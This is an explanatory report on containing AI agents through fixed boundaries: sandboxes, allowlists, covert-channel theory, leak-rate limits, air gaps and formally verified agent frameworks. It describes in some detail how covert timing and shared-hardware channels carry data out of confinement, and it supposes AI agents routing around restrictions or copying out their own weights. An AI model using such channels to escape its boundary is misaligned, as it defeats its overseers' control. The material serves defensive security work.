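# Can an AI System Be Confined Without Active Monitoring?

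## What does it mean to confine an AI system without monitoring it?

In computer security, confinement means limiting what a program can reach, affect or reveal, whatever it tries to do. Engineers have worked on it since at least the early 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and ran programs that strangers had written. Companies now apply the same techniques to AI systems, especially agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code, editing files or calling online services.

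In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two broad ways for an operator to limit the damage an agent can do. The operator can supervise the agent, for instance by having a person approve each step, or restrict what the agent is able to do, so that a bad step can affect little. Most companies use both. Restrictions are attractive partly because, as Anthropic remarks, a tight perimeter allows people to relax their oversight. This raises the question of how far restrictions can be relied on when no person or other program is watching the agent and ready to intervene.

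### What a boundary consists of

The boundary is the set of mechanisms that separates the confined system from everything it must not reach. It is often a sandbox, a restricted environment where code runs with limited access to files, networks and other programs. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that usually cannot access the file system or the network of the computer it runs on.

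A virtual machine is a computer created in software, with its own operating system. A layer called the hypervisor separates it from the physical computer it runs on. According to NIST's *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies*, one physical computer can host several virtual machines, all managed by the hypervisor.

Many boundaries also include an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or operations they permit. NIST, which uses the older name *whitelist*, gives hosts, email addresses and applications as typical entries. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the underlying design principle in 1975, which is to refuse access by default and specify the conditions for granting it. Forgetting an entry on an allowlist stops some useful work and leads a user to complain, whereas forgetting one on a list of forbidden destinations leaves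 a security hole that probably nobody will complain about.

For example, a coding agent might work in a virtual machine that has no network access and shares one folder with the host computer. The folder holds source files that a programmer wants repaired. The agent can read, rewrite and run those files inside the virtual machine. Nobody watches it work, and when it has finished, the programmer collects the result from the folder.

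Real products come close to this. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that had access only to a settings folder and the folder the user had chosen on the computer. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Unlike the coding agent above, it had a network connection, which an allowlist filtered. In both designs, the agent can still affect things outside the virtual machine through the folder. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that an agent with write access to a project folder can still modify the code in it.

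### Three activities that go by the name of monitoring

"Without monitoring" is ambiguous, because people use the word for three different activities.

Active monitoring means observing what the system does, judging it, and intervening if it looks wrong. The judge may be a person or a program. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an elaborate version, which the company uses when it trains and tests its own models. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (one of the fragments of text that a model produces in sequence) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and whatever reasoning is available for signs of violations such as data theft and unauthorised access. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes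 to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

A fixed-rule check allows or refuses each request by a rule set beforehand. One example is a network filter that passes traffic to four listed addresses and drops the rest. Some authors call this monitoring, and the traditional term for a mechanism that checks every access is "reference monitor". But the filter does not assess whether the agent is behaving well, and it applies the same rule whatever the agent's intentions.

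Inspection means checking that the boundary is intact. An engineer might confirm that the virtual machine still has no network adapter, or attack the boundary to see if it holds. OpenAI is investing in models that continuously test its boundaries against simulated attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that such work is necessary because a mistake that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use, since normal users don't try improper paths. For the same reason, they recommended mechanisms small and simple enough for people to examine line by line.

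Passive containment here means confinement that works through construction or through rules fixed in advance, with no one judging the system's behaviour while it runs. It excludes active monitoring but can include inspection.

The border between a rule and a judgement is not perfectly sharp. A classifier (a program trained to sort actions into acceptable and suspicious) is also fixed in advance, since its training ends before the agent starts. But nobody can tell beforehand how it will sort a new action, whereas anyone can read an allowlist, even a bad one, and see what it permits. The classifier's makers can only estimate how often it errs, and Anthropic concedes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". So a classifier that screens an agent's actions counts as active monitoring, even if no human is involved. A log that people read only after the job is over does not, because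 it cannot stop anything while the agent runs.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The classic statement of the problem is Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a customer who gives data to a service, meaning a program that belongs to someone else. The program may do its job badly, or it may leak the customer's data to the program's owner. The customer can detect bad work from wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign, so the customer needs a safeguard that prevents leaks beforehand. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary later described the aim as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.

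Lampson wanted to confine any program, including one written to leak information. He required that no program be able to leak under confinement, even if some stopped working.

He then listed the leaks he could think of, numbered from 0 to 6, and sorted the channels they use into three kinds. Storage channels are places the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Covert channels pass information through something not meant for communication. The table pairs each leak with its nearest counterpart for the coding agent.

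| How the service leaks | Kind of channel | Counterpart for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Keeps the data in memory until its owner calls it | Storage | Notes in the shared folder that a later session reads |
| 1. Writes to a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | A file elsewhere on the real computer, out of reach here |
| 2. Makes a temporary file and gives its owner access | Storage | A temporary file in the shared folder |
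| 3. Sends a message to a program its owner controls | Storage | A network request, impossible here without a network |
| 4. Encodes the data in its bill | Legitimate | The finished code |
| 5. Opens and closes files that its owner can test | Storage | The state of a file in the shared folder |
| 6. Varies how hard it works the computer | Covert | Processor load that other programs on the same computer can measure |

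In leak 4, the owner of a service must see the bill, so the amount charged can carry a message, though a strict format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits. Leak 5 exploits a safety feature of some systems, which stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it. A program that tries to write the file therefore learns whether another has it open. In leak 6, the service makes the whole computer slightly slower or faster, and an accomplice times it. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the service has some effect on the system.

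Lampson's remedies first require a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it cannot keep information within itself from one call to the next. A memoryless program can then be confined by a single rule, total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. A call is any transfer of control that the program causes. Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical" because even an ordinary request to the supervisor (roughly, the operating system) is a call, and so are the implicit ones that happen whenever the computer reads a disk or switches between programs.

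He therefore relaxed it with the rule of transitivity, which lets a confined program call another program that is either trusted or also confined. In the coding example, any software the agent starts also runs inside the virtual machine, so the rule holds. But nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must work correctly for a claim about the boundary to be true. For the coding agent, it includes at least the hypervisor, the hardware and the software that shares the folder.

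Two further rules deal with the legitimate and covert channels. Masking requires the customer to determine everything the service puts into them. Lampson compared a bill under this rule to an ordinary purchase order, where the vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the sum, and the vendor may decline the job. Enforcement requires the supervisor to make the program's effect on the covert channels match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Since this wastes a lot of computing resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to cap the amount.

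Lampson offered this as a plausibility argument. The supervisor's designers would have to list and block every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels may be impossible where programs share hardware, according to Purdue University's lecture notes, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*.

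The masking rule has a second difficulty when applied to an AI agent. A customer can compute a bill in advance, but a programmer who could compute the repaired code in advance would not need the agent. The main legitimate channel therefore stays unmasked, and it can carry as much data as the agent may write to its files. The shared folder also violates the requirement that the program be memoryless as soon as a second session opens it.

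### The nuclear industry's four grades

Lampson's rules cover what to block, but not how much a safeguard needs from outside to work. The nuclear industry has a better vocabulary for that. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compiled it because reactor designers were using terms like "passive" and "inherent safety" loosely and sometimes inconsistently. The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a passive component as one that needs no external input to operate.

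The reasoning behind the grades is simple. To move a plant from its normal state to a safe one, a device needs a signal to start, power to make the change, and some means to keep going afterwards. If the device supplies all of these itself, it is passive. The agency then distinguishes four categories:

- Category A has no signal, no external power or force, no moving parts and no moving fluid. The metal cladding around nuclear fuel belongs here, as does a building hardened against earthquakes.
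- Category B allows fluids to move, though only because of heat and pressure in the plant itself. An example is cooling water that circulates naturally through a heat exchanger in a pool.
- Category C allows mechanical parts to move as well, as in a relief valve that opens when the pressure behind it gets too high.
- Category D allows an outside signal to start the process, which then runs by itself. Control rods that fall by gravity once an automatic circuit releases them are an example. The starting energy must come from a store such as a battery, and the agency excludes starting by hand.

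The IAEA cautioned that a passive device is not necessarily reliable, and this caution applies well to computers too. Some of the experts were reluctant to count check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, as passive because they doubted that the valves were dependable enough. The group decided that the category should describe how a device operates, not how reliable it is. A device in a higher category is also not necessarily preferable to one in a lower category that does the same job.

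A passive reactor system relies on natural laws, and the agency lists "willful human interference" among the things that can still defeat it. The comparison with AI is limited because a capable agent, unlike cooling water, might search for a way around its boundary, so the interference can come from inside the container as well as outside.

### A comparable scale for AI

With that reservation, one can sketch a similar scale for AI, though it is an analogy and not an established standard. Because all software depends on electricity, the scale should measure how much judgement a safeguard requires instead of whether it needs power.

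The most passive form of confinement is the lack of any physical connection. A computer with no cable and no radio makes no decisions about network traffic, which resembles category A. The next most passive form is a fixed-rule check, which resembles categories B and C because the request itself triggers the response, as pressure opens a relief valve. An automatic shutdown on a simple trigger corresponds to category D. For example, a clock might stop the virtual machine after eight hours, or a circuit might cut the power if any traffic appears on a line that should be silent. The trigger compares one measurement with one limit, so no one has to interpret the agent's behaviour. Confinement that depends on judging behaviour is not passive. This excludes a classifier that screens actions and an operator who can switch the system off, much as the IAEA rules out manual starting.

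The coding agent ranks lower on this scale than "no network" suggests. The real computer probably has a network card, and the virtual machine lacks a connection only because the hypervisor does not provide one. That is a fixed rule in software, and it holds as long as the software is correct. Unplugging the real computer's network cable would move the network part of the boundary up to the most passive grade, but the shared folder would still depend on a rule.

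### What a claim of confinement has to name

The IAEA experts disliked unqualified claims and accepted "fail-safe" only when the kind of failure was stated. They advised against "walkaway safe" because people might think plant staff can actually walk away after an incident. They preferred to state a grace period, the length of time during which safety needs no human action. Work on AI safety has a similar convention in the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument about deployment "in a given context". For confinement, that context consists of the effects to be blocked, the skill of the confined system, and the period covered.

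Saltzer and Schroeder's division of security violations is a useful starting point for classifying harmful effects. An intruder may release information, modify it, or deny other people the use of it. The coding agent's boundary does well against release over the network and modification of files outside the folder. It does not block modification or deletion inside the folder, and it may not stop the agent from hogging the processor unless someone has set a quota. Saying that the agent "is confined" hides these differences. A claim to block every harmful effect would be very hard to support. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, and proving that it has been met requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

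A boundary that confines one program may fail against a more skilled one. Anthropic observes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, and in August 2026 it required its strictest security for work on Astra, a model that it thought might have reached a critical level of skill in cyberattacks. Lampson's demand is more ambitious because it covers any program, however skilled. *Containment Verification* (2026) revives that ambition for agents, with a method for proving that the software between an AI and the outside world enforces its rules for every output the AI could produce.

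The period is the easiest of these to forget. The IAEA document mentions the equivalent of shelf life, since metal corrodes and deforms. A software boundary can also become less reliable over time, as administrators change settings, updates replace parts of the hypervisor, and researchers discover existing flaws. The operator may also swap in a stronger model without changing the boundary.

A usable claim about the coding agent might then be that, for the next eight hours and on this version of the hypervisor, no model up to a stated level of hacking skill can send the programmer's files over a network or alter anything outside the shared folder. This claim is narrower than "the agent is safely contained", and someone could test it. But it doesn't cover what the agent's code does once the programmer takes it out of the folder and runs it.

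## Which harms can a fixed boundary block?

Anyone who claims that an AI system is confined has to say which effects are blocked, and fixed rules block some effects much better than others. A rule can stop an agent from deleting a file but cannot reliably stop it from giving a wrong answer. A rule can protect a secret, but usually only by also forbidding a lot of harmless activity.

### What a rule can express

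Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the theoretical limit of mechanisms that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy, as firewalls and reference monitors do. Schneider calls this execution monitoring, but this report counts it as a fixed-rule check because the rule is written beforehand. Such a mechanism has a record of what the program has done so far in this run, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

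Schneider showed that a mechanism of this kind can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold. Write p(σ) for "run σ is acceptable".

- Each run is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, so a system complies if p(σ) is true for every run σ that it can produce.
- A violation is final. If p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, it is also false for every longer run that begins with τ.
- Every violation shows at some finite point. If p(σ) is false, then it is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

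Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property. The second condition is needed because a program may halt at any moment. For example, a policy might let an agent take money from an account as long as it pays the money back. A mechanism cannot force the repayment, so it must either block the withdrawal or allow it knowing that the agent may never repay.

Policies within these limits can still be fairly elaborate. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The mechanism starts in a "no file read yet" state and switches to "file read" at the first read. After that, any attempt to send ends the run. Under this rule, the coding agent could download the software libraries it needs but would lose network access when it opened the first source file. A spending limit works similarly, with a running total in place of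 the two states.

A mechanism that can only stop a program cannot make it act. Schneider describes a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. The seller can still stop altogether and deliver nothing. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the processor" is a safety property, but stopping the program does not enforce it because the seconds keep passing. The rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead. Mechanisms that can suppress single actions or insert their own can enforce some policies that stopping the program cannot.

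Schneider also assumed that the program cannot tamper with the mechanism and that the mechanism receives every relevant step. The second assumption is often harder to satisfy. A ban on sending after reading works only if whoever writes it has identified every way to send, and Schneider warned that some may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For the coding agent, one of these might be a clipboard that the virtual machine shares with the host.

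The theorem implies that a rule stricter than necessary still enforces the looser policy, so an engineer who is unsure where the harm begins can set the boundary early. But the stricter rule also blocks useful work, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

### Why secrecy is different

Secrecy fails the first condition. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard definition, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. To check this, take any sequence w of commands from all the users, and delete every command that came from the first group, G. Then for every user u in the second group:

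out(w, u) = out(w without G's commands, u)

Here out(w, u) is what u sees after the system has carried out w. If some inputs are secret, outsiders must see the same outputs whatever those inputs were.

*Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, shows how easily a system can break this rule. A user with a high security clearance creates a file named "agents". When a user with a low clearance tries to create a file with the same name, the system refuses, so the second user can infer that the file exists. Neither user has read or written anything without permission. One can detect the leak only by comparing this run with one in which the first user creates no file and the second user's request succeeds.

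Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a general theory of such policies. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce, and every information-flow policy they examined was one. They also showed why ordinary engineering can break these policies. Suppose a program may print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left open. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. If an engineer then makes the program always print the secret bit, the new version does nothing the old one could not have done, yet it leaks the secret every time. Safety properties do not have this weakness, because removing possible behaviours can never violate them.

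Noninterference therefore has to come from the design. Someone has to examine how the system works and show that no path leads from the secret to the outsider. A person who actively monitored every step of one run might notice something odd, but they could not establish from that run alone that the agent leaked nothing.

A fixed rule can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy. Schneider observed that practical mechanisms do this by enforcing a policy that rules out information flow but also forbids other things. Removing the coding agent's network connection works this way, since it blocks harmless downloads along with leaks.

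Full noninterference is also more than most users want. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* gives the example of a login screen, which has to reveal whether a password guess was right. The Purdue University slides describe a similar problem with encryption. If a user encrypts a message with a random string, the encrypted text changes whenever the message changes, which violates noninterference even though a reader can learn nothing from the text. A looser standard, nondeducibility, requires only that outsiders can never rule out any possible secret. This is too weak, because the encryption would still pass if the "random" string consisted of zeros 99 per cent of the time, which would leave nearly all of the message readable.

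The coding agent cannot satisfy noninterference towards the programmer either, because the repaired code has to depend on the source files. The programmer can require noninterference only towards everyone else, and has to drop that requirement when publishing the code.

### Harms that lie in the meaning of the output

A false answer meets all three of Schneider's conditions, because it occurs within a single run, at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards undoes it. But his mechanism tests each step against a condition that a computer can always evaluate, and nobody knows how to write such a condition for "this statement is false" or "this bridge will fail under load". A rule can check that a drawing of the bridge has a permitted file type and size, but judging whether one of the bolts is too thin requires interpreting the drawing.

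Lampson saw no general technical remedy for a service that does its work badly, short of certifying the program, though wrong results would reveal the problem. But a subtle flaw in a design may not show until someone has built it, and a persuasive text can do harm without containing any false statements.

A fixed boundary can block incorrect outputs when someone has specified exactly what a correct output is. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so a boundary can refuse any proof that fails the check. Engineers can also make a rule block more harms by accepting requests only in a fixed format. If the agent has to pay through a form with fields for the payee and the amount, the boundary can check each field against what the rule allows.

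| Harm | What a rule would have to check | What a fixed boundary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to an unlisted server | The destination | Block it |
| Deleting a file outside the folder | The file's location | Block it |
| Paying a stranger, or paying too much | The payee and the amount | Block it |
| Paying an approved supplier for the wrong goods | Whether the purchase makes sense | Cap the total loss |
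| Leaking a secret through timing or shared load | What outsiders would have seen if the secret had been different | Separate the hardware, or slow the leak |
| A false answer or a flawed design | Whether the content is correct | Block it only where a formal specification exists |
| A persuasive text | Its effect on the reader | Limit its length and who receives it |

A fixed boundary can block some harms from a single kind of action, such as making payments, but not others. A spending limit caps how much an AI system can spend on bad purchases, but it still allows bad purchases below the limit. For many operators, that cap may be enough.

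### Covert channels and shared hardware

A proof of secrecy depends on which outputs its model includes. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users can also get information outside the modelled system, but did not try to describe that information. Much of it comes from shared hardware.

In *Timing Channels*, Van Vleck (1990) recalls how a colleague, Bob Mullen, convinced him to take timing channels seriously. In about 1976, while explaining the security of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, Van Vleck told Mullen that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen showed him two programs on a large Multics computer at MIT. A few seconds after someone typed text into one, the other printed it, with an occasional X where the two had fallen out of sync.

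The programs communicated through the computer's memory. The sender signaled by reading or skipping certain pages of a public library file. The receiver then read the same pages and timed how long each took. A page the sender had just read was already in memory and arrived quickly, while any other page had to come from the disk. Both programs were allowed to do all of this, so a rule that checked each request would have let every one through.

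Van Vleck concluded that any resource shared dynamically between programs is a channel. If one program's actions can make another wait, the second program can measure the wait. Shmatikov describes the same method with two virtual machines on one processor. The sender gives up its turn at once to send a 0 and uses the whole turn to send a 1. The receiver measures how soon its own turn comes. For a confined AI, the receiver could be any program on the same hardware, including another agent. OpenAI has tested agents communicating across virtual machines.

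Information can also leak into a confined agent through a side channel, in which another program reveals information unintentionally. Slides from Portland State University (2007) include a well-known example that Paul Kocher published in 1996. A common method of encryption works through the secret key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for every 1, so the running time depends on how many 1s the key contains. A confined agent that could time this calculation in a neighboring program might learn part of a key that the boundary was supposed to keep from it.

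In 1975, Lipner proposed giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. A program's clock would stop while another program held the processor, so it could not detect the delay. According to the Purdue University slides, it is unclear whether this can work, because users can also tell time from outside the system. A person at a terminal can look at a watch, and an agent that receives messages from outside can compare their arrival times.

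Some channels need no clock. In another of Shmatikov's examples, two virtual machines share a disk whose arm serves requests in the direction it is already moving. The receiver reads from position 150. The sender then reads from 140 or 160, which leaves the arm moving down or up. When the receiver then requests positions 139 and 161, the order in which the data arrive reveals the arm's direction, which conveys one bit.

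Engineers can close any particular covert channel by ending the sharing it depends on, but they lose the efficiency that sharing provides. Van Vleck noted that closing the processor channel would mean allocating time slots in advance and leaving the processor idle when a program did not need its slot. According to the Purdue University slides, Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Engineers would also have to find every channel. According to Shmatikov, an analysis of Secure Xenix, a hardened operating system, found 140 variables that programs could both see and alter, 25 of which could serve as covert channels.

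### Limiting the rate of a leak

The usual compromise, suggested by Lampson, is to leave the channels open and limit how much they can carry. Under a rule of thumb from US military computing in the 1980s, a covert channel is fast if it carries more than 100 bits a second, roughly the speed of many terminals at the time, and acceptable in most settings if it carries less than one. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) argues, however, that many applications should not tolerate even slow channels.

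Whether a limit on the leak rate is good enough depends on the size of the secret. At 100 bits a second, leaking a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2,500 years, while leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key takes 2.56 seconds.

| Secret | At 1 bit a second | At 100 bits a second | At 1 million bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 4 minutes | 2.6 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 1 megabyte of source code | 93 days | 22 hours | 8 seconds |
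| 1 terabyte of model weights | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 93 days |

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and those of a large model take up roughly a terabyte. Limiting how fast data can leave can protect something that large for far longer than anyone needs, but it does almost nothing for a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question. Even under a strict limit of one bit a second, a key would leak in about four minutes, and somewhat sooner in practice, since a thief who has most of the bits can guess the rest. It is better to keep small secrets outside the boundary, or to replace them faster than they can leak.

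The coding agent falls between these cases. A channel of 100 bits a second could carry about 360 kilobytes during the agent's eight-hour run, which might be all of a small project's source code or a minor part of a large one. The limit also has to apply to the combined rate of all channels. If a thousand computers each leaked a different part of the same terabyte at 100 bits a second, the leak would take two and a half years instead of 2,500.

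Anthropic has applied the idea to ordinary network traffic, where the rates are much higher. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the company's model weights. Anthropic had introduced these limits, which it described as preliminary, by the time it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They are among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at theft by criminals and other non-government attackers. The limits would also slow an AI system that tried to copy its own weights out.

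Anthropic wanted to use the size of the weights to the defender's advantage. It expected its limits on outbound traffic to become low enough, over time, that even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. When unusual traffic suggests a theft, security systems can block it. The limit itself is passive, but unless it is extremely low, its purpose is to slow a theft enough for active monitoring to catch it.

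To make the theft of one terabyte take a year, a company would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about 250,000 bits a second, or roughly 5,000 words of plain text a second. A service with millions of users probably sends out more than that in answers alone, so the company might not adopt a cap strict enough to work without detecting the theft. It could exempt the answers from the cap, but then they would become the obvious place to hide the stolen data.

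### Air gaps and one-way links

In 2025, Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep model weights on air-gapped networks, which have no network connection to the rest of the world, and it regarded the bandwidth limits as a step in that direction. An air gap is the most passive grade of confinement. If outsiders have no programs on the protected computers, it also leaves them without the shared processors, memory and disks that most covert channels require.

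A confined system can still leak information through physical emissions. Shmatikov lists sound, power consumption and reflections among the known side channels, along with Tempest (spying on the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off). Exploiting these channels generally requires a nearby receiver, so distance, shielding and guards can do much to prevent it.

The larger weakness of an air gap is usually the data that people carry across it by hand, since someone has to bring in software updates and take out results. An operator who copies an agent's work onto a portable drive reopens the legitimate channel. A one-terabyte drive carries in one trip what the 100-bit-per-second channel would take 2,500 years to send. The air gap also offers no protection against a flawed design on that drive.

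A one-way link, often called a data diode, is a less drastic measure. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so the hardware cannot send anything back. What the link protects depends on its direction.

If the link points inward, the protected system can receive data but cannot send any out through the link. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to repeat the data or add redundancy to correct errors. A return line for confirmations would let the protected system send information out by varying their timing. An inward link also does not stop harmful data from coming in, such as text that gets an agent to follow someone else's instructions.

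If the link carries data only outward, the operator can collect logs and results, but nobody can use the link to send commands to the system. This helps against intruders but does not protect secrets, since the system can leak as much data as the link can carry.

Most uses of AI need traffic in both directions, because users have to send questions and read the answers. An operator can install a one-way link for each direction and inspect and limit each link separately. Together, however, the two links restore much of the connection that the air gap removed.

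## Can a boundary be proved to hold whatever the AI does?

A one-way optical link blocks return traffic because a light sensor cannot transmit. Most boundaries are software, so no physical law enforces them, and the strongest justification for trusting them is a mathematical proof. A proof covers every request a confined system could make, including those nobody thought to test, as long as the real machine matches its mathematical description.

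*Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, applies this idea to AI agents. Moon and Varshney verify the agent framework, the ordinary program that receives the AI model's output and carries out the requested actions. They do not try to prove anything about the model itself, whose behaviour comes from training.

### The theorem

The framework declares a type that lists the forms an action can take. For an agent that handles files, these might be reading a file, writing a file and stopping. In the proof, a procedure with no body stands in for the AI. This procedure is specified only to return an action of the declared type, so the proof checker has to consider every such action, with every possible file name and text. Specialists call this technique "havoc". The proof therefore covers an AI that knows the framework's code and picks the most damaging action at every step.

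The engineer then writes a policy as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the framework's state before a step, a is the action the AI requests, e is the boundary event (what the framework does to the outside world), and s′ is the state afterwards. The action and the event are separate because the framework can refuse the action, in which case the event has no effect. Since the policy covers only one step of one run, it cannot express secrecy in the sense of noninterference. Moon and Varshney also exclude truthfulness and other matters of content.

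Two descriptions of the framework follow. The abstract model, M, is short and contains only what matters to the policy. The operational model, I, follows the real software closely. The engineer proves that every step of M satisfies its version of the policy, Π_M, whatever actions arrive. The engineer also proves that I refines M, which takes three conditions:

- M and I start in matching states.
- Whenever they are in matching states and I takes a step on action a, M can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leaves the two in matching states again.
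- If M's step satisfies Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies its own version of the policy, Π_I.

The theorem states that, under these conditions, every run of I satisfies the policy at every step. In symbols, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i:

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

For any run of I, there is a matching run of M with the same actions. The first condition ensures that the two models have matching starting points, and applying the second at each step extends the match to the whole run. Every run of M satisfies Π_M, so by the third condition the run of I satisfies Π_I. The proof represents the AI only as a sequence of actions and places no condition on that sequence.

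### An agent that may write in only one folder

Suppose an agent may write files only inside the folder /work/project. It has two possible actions, Write(p, t), which puts text t into the file at path p, and Stop. The policy is that if the event is Wrote(p), then p lies inside the folder. The abstract model handles a request as follows:

- On Write(p, t) with p inside the folder, it writes the file, and the event is Wrote(p).
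- On Write(p, t) with p anywhere else, it does nothing.
- On Stop, it ends the run.

Proving that the model satisfies the policy means checking these three cases. Only the first produces a Wrote event, and in that case p is inside the folder. The three cases cover every possible request, even though there are infinitely many paths and texts.

Matching the real code to the model is harder. The code receives a path as a string of characters, and an engineer might just check that the string begins with "/work/project". But "/work/project-old/notes" also begins that way, and it is in a different folder. Paths can also contain a symbol for "the folder above", and a link inside the folder can lead somewhere else. The engineer has to prove that whenever the check succeeds, the file the operating system opens is in the folder. The proof also requires that nobody rearranges the folders between the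 check and the write.

The proof does not depend on the agent's intelligence, just as a chess player's skill does not affect which squares a bishop can reach. A bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, because every diagonal move keeps it on the same colour. A more capable agent may find a mistake in the path check sooner, but if the proof is correct, the check has no such mistake. The proof does not cover actions outside the rules it assumes, just as the rule for bishops does not prevent a player from picking the piece up and putting it on a black square.

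### What Moon and Varshney verified

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. They used Dafny, a programming language that has a built-in proof checker and can translate verified code into Python. The policy allowed the agent to read only files under a given folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

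The clause on reading files requires each recorded path to start with the name of the permitted folder. This constrains only the text of the path, so showing that the file is actually in that folder needs a separate argument.

Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs. Dafny rejects faulty proofs, but a faulty specification can get through, and in one experiment one did. The agent retrieved documents from an approved list, but the policy template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the language model could see the framework's code, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the allowlist then held only because no calls were recorded, and no rule covered the documents. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automatic checks that Moon and Varshney had added to catch bad specifications. They propose a further check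 for rules that hold only because they apply to nothing.

Moon and Varshney believe that theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. A few months earlier, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) had made a similar claim for a small programming language in which people can write agents. Its proofs, checked in the proof assistant Lean, establish limits on how information flows in every agent written in the language.

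### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem is about modelled events. It applies to a running system only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the declared actions and appears in the model as an event, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can also reach the network through some overlooked part of Python, the theorem remains true but does not cover that route. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), which uses a logic solver to check an agent's actions, similarly assumes that an approved action has no side effects outside the model.

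Effect exclusivity is hard to arrange for an agent that writes and runs programs, like the coding agent in the virtual machine. Its list of actions would have to include "run this program", and the program could do things not on the list. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework offers such a general action, its guarantee is no stronger than that action allows. The useful boundary for a coding agent is therefore in the operating system or the hypervisor, which every program has to go through to reach a file or a network.

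Even a narrow framework depends on the layers beneath it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a check on what an agent's add-on programs may do, but the sandbox must still permit or deny each write request that passes the check. Moon and Varshney's trusted base includes the policy itself, Dafny, the code that turns the model's raw output into actions, and the Python runtime, operating system and hardware underneath.

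A verified framework that runs on Linux must trust the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware, which has more than 40 million lines of code. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws that could give a program privileges it should not have, for about $1.21 million. An AI that could find and use one of these flaws would not need to defeat the framework.

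### seL4 and the size of the trusted base

seL4 is the best-known attempt to shrink this base. It is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to separate programs with fewer privileges. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, it has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and it was the first kernel for which anyone proved that the code matches its specification. Klein (2009) reported that proof, which still took the compiler for granted. The compiler translates source code into the binary instructions that a processor runs, and a separate tool now proves that the translation is faithful.

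Later proofs cover security. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, an application on a suitably configured seL4 system cannot modify data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with other applications' access to resources (availability), or learn their information without permission (confidentiality). The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, completed in 2026, finished the set of security proofs for that architecture.

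The developers publish a list of what they have not proved, in seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main items are these:

| What the proofs take for granted | Details |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its initial state |
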